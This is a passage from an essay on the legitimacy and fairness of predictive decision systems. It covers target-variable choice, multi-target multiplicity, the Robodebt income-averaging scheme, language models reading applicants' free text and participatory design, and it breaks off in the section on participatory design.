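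Third, the training data may not match the people the system is used on. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool, uses 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data, so its thresholds lead courts to detain too many people. Fourth, some outcomes are just hard to predict. COMPAS had access to 137 features, but a simple model with two did nearly as well. Epic, a health software company, said its tool for predicting sepsis had an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and a later study measured 0.63. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't, so guessing scores 0.5.)

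Another objection is that adjusting a model does nothing about the inequalities that produce different error rates. A further objection is that proper appeals need staff, which reduces the savings that made automation attractive. People also adapt to whatever a model rewards. For example, one proposed score would have allocated donated kidneys by predicted years of life after the transplant. This would have given patients whose kidneys failed young a better chance of a transplant, so younger patients would have had less reason to look after their kidneys.

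Wang and colleagues check seven objections against eight systems and report some evidence for all 56 pairs. For 34 pairs, including all seven for Velogica, they class the evidence as partial or circumstantial, which can mean that it comes from research on a similar system or from their own analysis. They plausibly attribute this to secretive companies and a shortage of research. But more than half of the concrete evidence concerns COMPAS and the Allegheny tool, so the general claim depends heavily on their argument about how developers build such models.

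Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, and that developers should have to show why a particular system is not harmful. Until now, civil society groups have had to prove the harm, one system at a time. Wang and colleagues argue that power over people always needs justification, and that the public accepted these systems because developers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A developer who can't show that a system delivers these has not met even a minimal standard. Putting the burden on developers is also practical, because they usually have the data. The standard of justification rises with the stakes, so a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday has little to justify. The standard is higher for a government than for a private firm, higher when people can't go elsewhere, and higher for a burden such as jail than for an opportunity.

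### The best case for prediction

A presumption against these systems does harm if they are better than what they replace. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, cites Jon Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation of bail decisions, which found that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime, while also reducing racial disparities. A defendant who would go free under the algorithm has a strong reason to prefer it, even if nobody consulted her about it.

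Rules and officials also have weaknesses. Wang and colleagues summarise an argument by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang that officials write eligibility rules by intuition, sort people into crude categories such as "in poverty", and never test whether the rules work. Well-organised groups can lobby for a category that favours them. Individual judgment is inconsistent, and an official who relies on it doesn't have to state a goal. A model at least has a written target, so anyone who knows the target can criticise it.

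Wang and colleagues reply that a prediction is seldom enough to decide what to do. In an earlier paper, Kleinberg and three co-authors had compared some policy problems to deciding whether to carry an umbrella, which requires only a forecast because the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Their main example was hip and knee replacements, which are futile for patients who die soon afterwards. By their estimate, giving the operations of the 10% of patients at highest risk of death to healthier ones would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Wang and colleagues object that about 80% of these decisions would be wrong. This objection is a little unfair, because someone has to wait if operations are scarce, and the healthier patients would benefit. Wang and colleagues' better point is that patients differ in how much they want the operation and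 how much risk they will accept, and the proposal had no way to account for this.

The bail simulation also leaves open how much crime would justify jailing someone. Narayanan cites a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. They concluded from the answers that even a short time in jail does grave harm, and that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify it. Hypothetical choices like these are a rough guide to policy, but if the conclusion is even roughly right, the algorithm would be improving a practice that courts should mostly give up.

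Simple categories have their own advantages. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American authorities prioritised groups such as health workers and older people rather than ranking everyone by predicted risk of death. As Wang and colleagues point out, this let the public debate whether health workers deserved priority for the risks they had taken, and individuals could see the criteria and plan around them. For scarce goods such as college places, where nobody can predict success well, they also suggest a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they doubt that a lottery would suit bail.

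### Whether an algorithm can be fair at all

Narayanan, who co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, argues that asking "Is this algorithm fair?" is close to a category error. The question could be about the algorithm's statistics, which reveal little about what happens to people, or about the whole system for making decisions, which nobody can judge by examining the algorithm alone. Even if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS, he says, courts would still be jailing people for what they might do, using scores that defendants could hardly understand or challenge.

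Narayanan's example from hiring is closer to the concerns of relational equality. Some employers make applicants record video answers for software to assess, or play a game that measures how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background of one applicant's video, a tool called Retorio gave a much higher score. Employers use such tools mostly to fill low-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Narayanan thinks the tools demean applicants even if they treat every race and gender alike.

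He also explains why turning a policy into a prediction is hard to do well. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials find out how much they value speed or accuracy, say, by choosing between actual policies, rather than by agreeing on their values first and then looking for a policy that serves them. But a model needs its goal in advance. If officials can't supply one, the most persistent party may get its way, or the engineers may pick whatever is technically convenient. Narayanan says this has happened with donated organs, where algorithms have favoured maximising benefit over other moral considerations without much public debate.

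"Category error" is too strong a verdict on the field. Differences in error rates are real. Narayanan treats them as useful warning signs, and he credits public pressure over bias with getting some systems changed. Having to state a goal can also help the people affected, since it is hard to object to a goal that nobody has stated. Narayanan agrees, and he wants officials to publish their goals and to revise them after seeing which decisions a model would make.

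Narayanan suggests that engineers like statistical fairness partly because it lets them set aside the organisation around the software. In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues named this the framing trap, one of five mistakes that designers make when they abstract software from its social setting. For example, after Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan quotes, this was because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges elsewhere, which a study of the score alone would have missed.

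Designers fall into the portability trap when they reuse a system in a setting it wasn't built for. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which courts now use across the country even though its developers validated it on a small sample of defendants in Ohio. Designers fall into the formalism trap when they treat a mathematical definition as the whole meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and is still disputed. Equalised odds, for example, doesn't take into account whether a person was given a hearing.

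The ripple effect trap is to overlook how people change their behaviour once a system is in use. Families that the Allegheny tool flags may withdraw from community networks because they feel watched, which isolates them and adds to the stress of parenting. The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be technical. Courts use risk scores partly because some defendants don't turn up, but Wang and colleagues cite a study in which reminders of court dates reduced the number of defendants who failed to appear.

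### Choosing what to predict

Suppose a firm has one sales job and two applicants. Its models predict that A will sell $90,000 a year and stay for one year, and that B will sell $70,000 a year and stay for four. With these same predictions, the firm hires A if it ranks applicants by yearly sales, but B if it ranks them by total sales before they leave, since B's total is $280,000 and A's is $90,000.

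Neither target is obviously correct. If the firm could replace A every year with someone equally good, sales would total $360,000 over four years, $80,000 more than B would sell. That would take three replacements, so A is the better choice only if each costs less than about $26,700. Both targets also ignore how the applicants treat customers and colleagues. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) suggests that employers may define a good salesperson by sales figures because those are easier to monitor than whether someone is personable.

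The target also determines which arguments can help B in an appeal. If the firm ranks by yearly sales, how long she stays in her jobs doesn't matter, and she would have to show that the model underestimated her sales by more than $20,000 a year. Even a careful reviewer could be unable to help her, because the model was right about what it was meant to predict.

Groups may fare differently under different targets. If people who care for relatives tend to leave jobs sooner, using total sales as the target will count against them, while using yearly sales won't. Passi and Barocas add that records may measure a target less accurately for some groups, or that the available features may predict it less well. Mismeasurement is particularly hard to notice because developers usually test a model against the same kind of records they used to train it.

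Sometimes the problem is the goal itself. Passi and Barocas discuss how American universities use predictions to get the most from their financial aid. A $20,000 scholarship might cover the full tuition of one poor student. The same money split four ways might attract four wealthier students who each pay the remaining $15,000, bringing in an extra $240,000 over four years. A more accurate model of how applicants respond to discounts would only make this policy work better, and the poor student would have no error to appeal.

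Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, identify value judgments in every part of an optimisation problem: the objective to maximise, the decision variables that someone can adjust, and the constraints that the solution must satisfy. In their example of a city's public transport, a private company might maximise profit under a contract that requires some service to poor neighbourhoods, while a public agency might maximise access within a budget. Both arrangements take account of access and money, but the company has no reason to provide more access than the contract requires. Similarly, a bank that treats appeals as a legal constraint on its profits will tend to offer the cheapest appeal that the law allows.

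The choice of decision variables assumes that somebody is in control and should be. If the bank's only variable is its threshold, then giving borrowers a say in it isn't an option. Laufer and colleagues also warn against treating linked decisions as separate, ignoring the goals of other people involved, measuring badly, and using rough approximations without checking how far they are from the best solution. Finally, they warn that calling a choice "optimal" can make it look justified when it is only the best way to reach a goal that nobody has defended. They argue from examples, many from logistics and business, which show how these mistakes happen but not how often.

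### How lead quality became a credit score

Passi and Barocas studied how a company chose what to predict. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at an American firm, which they call DataVector, and they draw on more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. One of the firm's subsidiaries, "CarCorp", collected details from people with poor credit who wanted to finance a car, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. CarCorp's project manager wanted to improve the leads' quality so that dealers would keep buying them.

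The staff first had to decide what lead quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer stocked the car she wanted. They all agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, so they defined quality as financeability, or how likely the person was to get a loan. Because dealers had different approval processes, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to finance her.

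Matching required records of which people the dealers had approved. CarCorp processed nearly two million leads in 2017, but few dealers shared their decisions with it because they had little to gain. The data scientists said that matching was impossible without those records and asked the business team to start collecting them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

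They settled on credit scores, which matter a great deal to dealers. CarCorp could not legally get exact scores from the credit bureaus without each person's consent. For about a tenth of its leads, it had a range, such as 476–525, from business partners or other sellers of leads. The data scientists hoped to predict the ranges for everyone else, but the partners divided the scale in different places and their ranges overlapped. The business analysts then suggested a simplification. According to market analysis and some word of mouth, people with scores above 500 were much more likely to be approved, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above 500.

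With the new target, the models were inaccurate where accuracy mattered most. Many people were in the 476–525 range, close enough to the line that nobody knew which side they were on, and there the models did only slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by postcode didn't help. The team considered buying data from Experian, a credit bureau, but couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it. Two months later the company halted the project.

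Each step was reasonable given the available data, but they changed what would happen to borrowers. Under the matching plan, almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the 500 rule, a person with a score of 480 might never reach one, even if dealers had financed people like her before. Passi and Barocas don't assume that matching was fairer, because it would have reproduced the dealers' existing preferences, including any prejudices, while a common threshold might have led dealers to consider people they usually ignored. The staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of either plan.

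Passi and Barocas interviewed data scientists, analysts, managers and executives. Borrowers took no part in choosing the target. One analyst blamed the failure on the company having no way of knowing which of a "thousand reasons" lay behind someone's bad credit, such as a divorce, a gambling problem or an unstable income in the past. Many borrowers could have told the company which reason applied to them. The study can't show what the 500 rule would have done in practice, because the company never finished the system. The study also covers only one case, although the researchers say they saw similar dynamics in other projects at the firm.

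### Health costs in place of illness

The best-known example of a bad proxy affected patients at a large academic hospital, which used a system to find those who needed extra care. The system, which Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019, predicted each patient's health-care costs, and patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for consideration. But Black patients in the United States generally incur lower costs than equally ill white patients, partly because they have less access to care, so the system put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

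Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other $7,000 because she finds it harder to see a doctor. A model that predicts both amounts perfectly still ranks the second patient lower. If she complained and the hospital checked her bills, it would find no error in the prediction.

Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, returned to this case using a partly artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team had released in place of the confidential records. They trained separate models to predict total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic illnesses, and selected the top 3% of patients by each. The choice of target changed the percentage of selected patients who were Black by more than ten points, but changed the share of total costs, or of chronic illness, that the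 selected patients accounted for by less than five. On these data, the hospital could have chosen a fairer target with little loss on either of those measures.

An organisation can also combine several targets by giving each a weight. Suppose the sales firm puts its predictions on a scale from 0 to 1. A gets 1.0 for sales and 0.2 for staying, while B gets 0.7 and 0.9. If sales has weight w and staying has weight 1 − w, A's total is w + 0.2(1 − w) and B's is 0.7w + 0.9(1 − w). A scores higher only if w is greater than 0.7. Watson-Daniels and colleagues call a person's result ambiguous if some weights would select her and others wouldn't, and call the general phenomenon multi-target multiplicity. It extends the older idea of predictive multiplicity, in which equally good models of one target give the same person different predictions.

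In the health data, nearly 5% of results were ambiguous when the researchers varied the weights on the three targets. When they kept a single target and varied only the model, allowing slightly less accurate versions, the figure was between about 1% and 2%. The comparison is inexact because, under the formulas they cite, the 5% is a share of all patients and the lower figures are shares of those selected. When they selected the top 10% of patients, more than half of those chosen were the same whatever the weights. This is grounds for confidence in those decisions, as they say, but nearly half of the places may have depended on the weights. A hospital that turned away one of the affected patients should justify its choice of weights to her.

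The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which decides who gets priority for housing among homeless people, adds together predictions of three events: a hospital stay for mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. Adding them is a decision about how much each one counts, and a person left without housing could reasonably ask for the reasons behind it.

### Tools for comparing targets

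*Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2025) presents FairTargetSim, a free online simulator meant to make the choice of target easier to see. The user plays an employer and twice sets sliders for how much memory, reasoning, attention and two other mental traits matter in a good employee. The simulator trains a model for each definition, using real people's scores on cognitive tests. Charts then show whom each model would select by gender, age, education and nationality, often with large differences.

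Gala and colleagues intend the simulator for developers, managers, teachers and people affected by hiring algorithms. A job applicant could use it, since it needs no programming. But they leave user tests to future work, so there is no evidence yet that it changes how anyone chooses a target. Its target definitions are also invented. Real employers often train such models by picking out current staff they consider good, and an outsider can't recreate that choice without the employer's data.

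Guo, Gotz and Wang (2026), in *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables*, tested what happens when people can try out targets quickly. They recruited 48 students who had taken at least a machine learning course or tutorial, and asked them to find a proxy for whether COVID-19 had harmed students' mental health or academic performance. Participants could use one of ten yes-or-no survey items or join two with "or", which gave them 55 possible proxies. The software trained a model for each proxy they tried and reported its sensitivity, the proportion of true cases the model found.

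Some participants got no recommendations. Others saw a list of proxies ranked by sensitivity, by relevance to the goal, or by both. Those who had no recommendations or the sensitivity ranking chose proxies that were easier to predict but 1.1 to 1.3 standard deviations less relevant than those chosen by the groups whose rankings included relevance. Without recommendations, people tended to begin with relevant proxies and drift towards ones with better scores. Guo and colleagues call this performance bias. It resembles what happened at CarCorp, except that the students gave up relevance while the relevant options were still available.

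The software measured relevance crudely, using a language model to compare the wording of each proxy with the wording of the goal. But the pattern was the same when the researchers used the participants' own judgments of relevance. The choice of sensitivity may have mattered more, since a model can find more true cases by flagging more people. Professionals who have to live with the consequences might also choose more carefully than students in a session of about an hour.

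The experiment supports showing developers a measure of relevance alongside accuracy, but it gives little evidence about whether such tools would help anyone else take part. The participants were students choosing a target about students, so they had some experience of the problem, but they also had technical training that most job applicants and benefit claimants lack. Both tools also let people compare only the targets that someone can build from data already collected. A rejected applicant might use FairTargetSim to show that another definition of a good employee would select more people like her, but she would still need an employer who was willing, or obliged, to respond.

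## What fixed inputs, categories and actions leave out

After developers choose a target, they still have to decide what information the system will use about each person and what can happen to her as a result. The loan applicant who missed three payments while she was in hospital, for example, had nowhere on the bank's form to say so. If people who fall behind through illness usually repay their later loans, knowing why she missed the payments would help the bank predict whether she will repay.

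### Why an unrecorded fact cannot change a decision

Suppose a bank approves a loan when the score s(x) is at least c, where x is everything it has recorded about the applicant. Let z be a fact it has not recorded, such as a stay in hospital. Two applicants with the same x get the same score and therefore the same decision, even if z differs between them. This is true of any function of x, however accurate, whether it is a few lines of arithmetic or a large neural network.

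The model accounts for z, but only on average. Suppose 100 applicants have identical records, including three missed payments each. Fifty missed them because of illness, and 48 of those would repay a new loan. Of the other fifty, 29 would. Because the records are identical, the model gives all 100 applicants the same score of 0.77, the average of 0.96 and 0.58. With the threshold at 0.8, the bank refuses them all. If it had known about the illnesses, it would have lent to the first fifty.

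Fairness constraints on the outputs don't solve this. If the bank adjusts its decisions to satisfy demographic parity or equalised odds, the decisions may depend on the applicant's group and a random number as well as x, but still not on z. Even a rule requiring equal error rates for people who had been ill would only make the bank choose a different function of x. If the bank lowered the threshold for our applicant's group to 0.75, she would get her loan, but so would everyone in the group with the same record, whatever their reason for missing payments.

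For an applicant's illness to count, the bank has to add it to the model's inputs, let someone override the score, or hear an appeal. Adding a question about illness helps only if the bank also has the answer for past borrowers, because the model has to learn from their records how illness relates to repayment. A person who can override the score or decide an appeal can consider the illness immediately, but may misjudge it.

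Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, offer a test of whether a person's judgment adds anything to a model's. Suppose two patients have identical chest X-rays but only one has a collapsed lung. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) calls such patients "observationally indistinguishable". If a doctor can tell many such pairs apart more often than chance, she must be using information that isn't in the X-rays, perhaps from examining the patients. Identical X-rays are rare in practice, so Alur and colleagues look for groups of patients within which every available model's predictions are at most weakly related to the outcome. Within each group, they fit a simple formula that predicts the outcome from the doctor's opinion.

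They prove that this makes the average squared error lower than that of any of those models by at least four times the squared covariance between the opinion and the outcome, apart from a small approximation error. In the bank example, suppose an officer gives a 1 to applicants who were ill and a 0 to the rest. The covariance is 0.48 − 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.095, and four times its square is about 0.036. The error falls by that amount, from 0.177 to 0.141. If the officer's opinion had no relation to repayment, the covariance would be zero and the formula would give the opinion no weight.

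In the X-ray experiment, doctors were no more accurate than the models on average, but their judgment could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify these patients in advance. Radiology is a favourable case for human judgment, because doctors have long training and may have seen the patient. A loan officer who has only the same form as the model might contribute nothing useful or might introduce prejudice.

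### Questions and categories on the form

A missing fact is hard to detect by checking the file. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) call a decision "epistemically correct" if the person's features justify it at the chosen threshold, and "normatively correct" if it matches the truth that the decision maker cares about, such as whether the person would repay. Refusing the applicant who had been in hospital is epistemically correct, since people with her record repay 77% of the time, but normatively incorrect if she would have repaid. A reviewer who confirmed that she had missed three payments and that the model was working would find no mistake.

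Forms also lose information when they ask the right question but offer too few answers. Suppose a benefit form asks why claimants left their last job and offers only "dismissed", "made redundant" or "resigned". A woman who left because her employer had cut her shifts to almost nothing has to tick "resigned", and so does a man who wanted a long holiday. The system then can't tell their reasons apart. An "other" box with space to explain would help if an official read it, but a model trained only on the ticks would treat all "other" answers alike.

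Older paper-based systems had the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares predictive models with a "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning what the organisation would do without a model. Often it would rank people by category. The paper cites research on American housing vouchers in which the priority categories mixed traditional ideas about the deserving poor with local ties and health needs, and did not follow from any stated goal for housing. Someone who desperately needed a home but fitted none of the categories would have fared no better with a clerk than with a model, unless the clerk could make exceptions.

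An agency could collect more information before deciding, but people can be harmed while it waits. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models a planner who watches people over time and has a fixed budget to protect some of them from an event such as eviction. If 100 tenants each have a 50% chance of eviction each month and another 100 have a 10% chance, then after three months without help, about 12 of the first group and 73 of the second are still in their homes. The agency knows more about each remaining tenant by then, but it is too late to prevent the eviction of most of the high-risk group.

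Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking of the remaining people can also get worse, because the highest-risk people were the easiest to identify and leave first. The case for acting early is stronger when risks are more unequal or the budget is larger. These results come from a mathematical model in which each person's risk stays constant and anyone who is evicted can no longer be helped. Waiting does less harm when an agency can still rehouse people after an eviction.

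### Thresholds, actions and budgets

Freiesleben and colleagues describe setting a threshold as an ethical decision about which errors to risk. If a default cost the bank $3,000 instead of $4,000, its threshold would fall from 0.8 to 0.75 and our applicant would get her loan. No fact about her life bears on which cost figure is right, so she can't contest the figure in an appeal limited to her own case.

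The list of possible actions can matter even when the record is complete. Liu and colleagues list the options that American judges usually have before trial: unconditional release, release with conditions such as supervision or drug testing, money bail, and detention. Suppose a defendant is likely to miss her hearing because she has nobody to look after her children. A risk tool that records this will raise her predicted chance of failing to appear. The court could solve the problem by arranging childcare, but if that isn't on the list, telling the court about her children may only hurt her.

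Legislators and courts can change the list. When New Jersey almost eliminated money bail in 2017, it also required judges to consider a risk score but left the final decision to them. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects of such tools are hard to separate from those of the reforms that accompany them.

Reported results in education are also mixed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. An observational study suggested that Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropouts had little or no effect. The programmes differ in too many ways to tell why their results were different, but a warning can help a student only if the school has something useful to offer her.

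In many public services, the budget decides how many people get help. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, studied this using German administrative records on 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on spells from 2010 and 2011 to predict how many days a new jobseeker would stay unemployed, and tested it on spells from 2015. The model explained 15% of the variation in duration, which is typical for such predictions. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

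Out of 1,000 jobseekers, about 150 would become long-term unemployed. If the employment service could interview only the 100 with the longest predicted spells of unemployment, it would reach 28% of the 150, or 42 people. With 250 interviews it would reach 56%, or 84 people. It would need about 400 interviews to reach three-quarters of them. Better predictions would help, but even with a perfect model, 100 interviews would leave out 50 of the 150. In that case, no claimant's evidence about herself could increase the number who get help, because if she persuaded the service to see her, someone else would lose a place.

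Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared two ways to find more of these people: interviewing another 10% of all jobseekers, or improving the model so that it explained another 10 percentage points of the variation. For a model like theirs, the extra interviews generally found more. Their theoretical results are similar, except when predictions are nearly useless or nearly perfect. But interviews that find twice as many people as the better model are the better investment only if they cost less than twice as much.

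The researchers simulated the better model by shrinking all the errors by the same proportion, but a real improvement might help some people much more than others. They also assumed that selecting someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That is reasonable for an interview at a job centre, but not for a system that selects people to pay a debt.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, which became known as Robodebt, to find and recover welfare overpayments. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, reported on it in 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces the commission's overview.

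By law, a recipient's benefit depended on what she actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only a total from each employer, for a period of up to a full financial year. The system divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period, which officials called income averaging. If the average was higher than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system treated her as overpaid.

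In this example, which simplifies the benefit rules, two people each spend 13 fortnights of a year on benefit and 13 off it. Benefit falls by half of any income above A$150 a fortnight.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Earned in each fortnight off benefit | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Earned in each fortnight on benefit | Nothing | A$1,000 |
| Declared while on benefit | Nothing | Nothing |
| Yearly total in tax records | A$26,000 | A$26,000 |
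| Average per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Debt raised by averaging | A$5,525 | A$5,525 |
| Debt really owed | Nothing | A$5,525 |

Averaging gives each of them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight. On that basis, each was overpaid by half of A$850, or A$425, in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit, for a total of A$5,525. Person B does owe this, because she worked while claiming and didn't declare it, but Person A owes nothing. They differ in when they earned the money, but their records don't show this and are identical. Even if the government had adjusted the system to make equal numbers of errors in every ethnic group, the system would still have treated these two people the same way if they belonged to the same group.

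The mismatch between the two sets of records was a good reason to ask questions, and before Robodebt officials used it that way. Each year they picked about 20,000 files that looked most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt. If she didn't reply or couldn't explain the difference, the system averaged her income and could add a 10% penalty, which would bring Person A's false debt to A$6,077.50.

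Many people had little chance of disproving the government's claims. The government asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people got in touch. Officials left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. Some people logged on and confirmed their correct yearly total without being warned that the system would then average it.

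After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as it had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, or 76% of those who had been through the online system. Almost none of them are likely to have had the steady income that averaging assumed. The Australian National University news article *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes social policy researcher Peter Whiteford's analysis of data that the government gave the commission. He found that almost nobody with earnings had completely stable ones. Since 1980 Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual work.

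Appeals helped individuals without changing the system. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled several debts because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal didn't publish these decisions, so other recipients couldn't easily use them.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after two people took it to court. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It agreed to cancel the debts, refund the money and pay another A$112 million. A mother told the court that her son had killed himself after the government demanded money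 she says he didn't owe.

In 2021 the court saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the system was unlawful. The royal commission later found dishonesty and collusion to hide the system's lack of a legal basis. The claimants' lawyers appealed the settlement, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share this money and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that introduced Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

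### The case for fixed rules

Defenders of fixed rules can also cite Robodebt, because the scheme broke one. The law tied benefits to actual fortnightly income, and as early as 2014 government lawyers had warned that averaging income might not comply. Judges could hold the government to that definite rule. Recipients would have had a harder case if the law had told officials to assess income in whatever way seemed reasonable.

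A fixed list of inputs also keeps out facts that shouldn't count. If a claimant's religion isn't in x, and nothing else in x reveals it, an official's dislike of her religion can't affect the result. The argument about z applies here too, this time in the claimant's favour. An official who can consider the illness behind a missed payment can also consider whether the applicant seemed grateful. Discretion may also favour confident, articulate people. The royal commission noted that seeking a review of a Robodebt decision took confidence and an understanding of what had happened, which many recipients lacked.

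Simple rules can be cheap without losing much accuracy. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compared their German model with a decision tree that asks at most four questions about each jobseeker. The tree's R², the share of variation it explained, was 5% lower, and it found 1% to 8% fewer of the people at highest risk. But it fits on one sheet of paper and caseworkers can explain it. An employment service could spend the money it saved on more interviews, which might make up for the lost accuracy.

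A person can apply a published rule to her own case and see whether the agency followed it, which she can't do with an official's impression of her. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, none of which was to give up automated decisions. They include a consistent legal framework for such decisions, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. The Commission also suggested a body to audit these systems.

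These are good reasons to apply the same rule to everyone, but they don't require an agency to treat its records as complete. Fixed inputs work well when only a few facts matter and the agency has reliable records of them, such as a person's age when she claims a pension. They work badly when people's reasons vary too much to list. An agency can keep a fixed rule for most cases and let officials consider other facts where its records are known to be poor. It should also matter who has to fill the gaps in those records. Before Robodebt, an officer with legal powers asked the employer for the missing dates. It is hard to justify shifting that work to a claimant with no such powers and then charging her when she fails to get the dates.

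### Letting people explain in their own words

A language model can read an applicant's own account of her situation, so an agency might no longer have to choose between a short form and an official's discretion. How much this helps depends on what the system does with the text.

*PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for organisations that provide mental health and related support. Staff enter a person's background and goals, and the language model GPT-4 extracts facts such as age, monthly income and total savings. The developers used government websites to write fixed formulas that estimate whether the person is likely to qualify for each benefit. They chose this design because GPT-4 might give outdated or incorrect answers if it were used to determine eligibility.

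This is a sensible way to avoid errors, and it spares people from having to fit their lives into a form. But the eligibility estimate still depends only on a few recorded features. Two accounts that yield the same age, income, savings and other extracted facts get the same estimate, however much they differ otherwise. An agency that made decisions this way could leave a claimant thinking that her whole explanation had counted when the system had discarded most of it. This limit would be harder to notice than on a paper form, where she can see which questions are missing.

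*PeerCoPilot* uses free text more fully when it recommends services. The model identifies what the person needs and searches for matches among more than 1,300 resources that staff have checked. An unusual detail can change the result because the list is long enough to include a resource that fits.

The alternative is to let the language model judge the whole account. Alur and colleagues extend their proof to free text, such as a doctor's notes. They show that predictions from the text can improve on any model that lacks it, if the text contains information about the outcome and the predictions are well calibrated. But an applicant's writing also reveals things about her that shouldn't affect the decision.

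Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested this with two open models, Llama3 and Qwen3. They took 8,011 real conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and added the same questions to the end of each. Some questions gave all the facts relevant to an American government benefit and asked whether the user qualified. Others concerned medical advice, legal rights, politically charged facts and salaries. The right answer never depended on who was asking, yet both models' answers varied with the user's ethnicity and gender in all five areas. In some areas, the answers differed between groups on more than half of the questions. Qwen3's answers to the benefit questions varied with users' identities much more than Llama3's did.

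The figures show how often the researchers could detect a difference, and with thousands of conversations they could detect even a small one. For yes-or-no questions, they measured the probability the model gave to each answer, so a difference didn't necessarily change the answer. The earlier conversations also varied in subject, so the effect may not come from wording alone. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. Still, an agency that lets a language model decide from free text should run the same kind of test, because otherwise it could bring back the caseworker's prejudices along with the relevant facts.

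A safer design would have the model extract the facts, show them to the claimant for correction, and send anything the formula can't use to an official with the power to act on it. This takes staff time, which the agency often hoped to save. It also doesn't change the budget or the list of available actions. A language model may correctly identify that a defendant will miss her hearing because she has no childcare, but the court must still be able to provide childcare.

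## Who takes part in the design, and when

Participatory design involves the people a system affects while the system can still change. For example, a parent who once missed a court hearing could tell the designers of a risk tool that the court needs a way to arrange childcare, if they ask her before they fix the list of options. Participants' influence depends on how far their views bind the designers and on which decisions are still open when they join.

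### Degrees and stages

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, describe three degrees of participation. In closed design, an organisation relies on its own data and assumptions. In mediated participation, it collects people's views and then designs the system as it sees fit. In direct participation, people's input goes straight into the finished algorithm. Closed design can be reasonable if the goal is uncontroversial, such as shortening drivers' journeys. Direct participation is more suitable when an organisation depends on people's trust.

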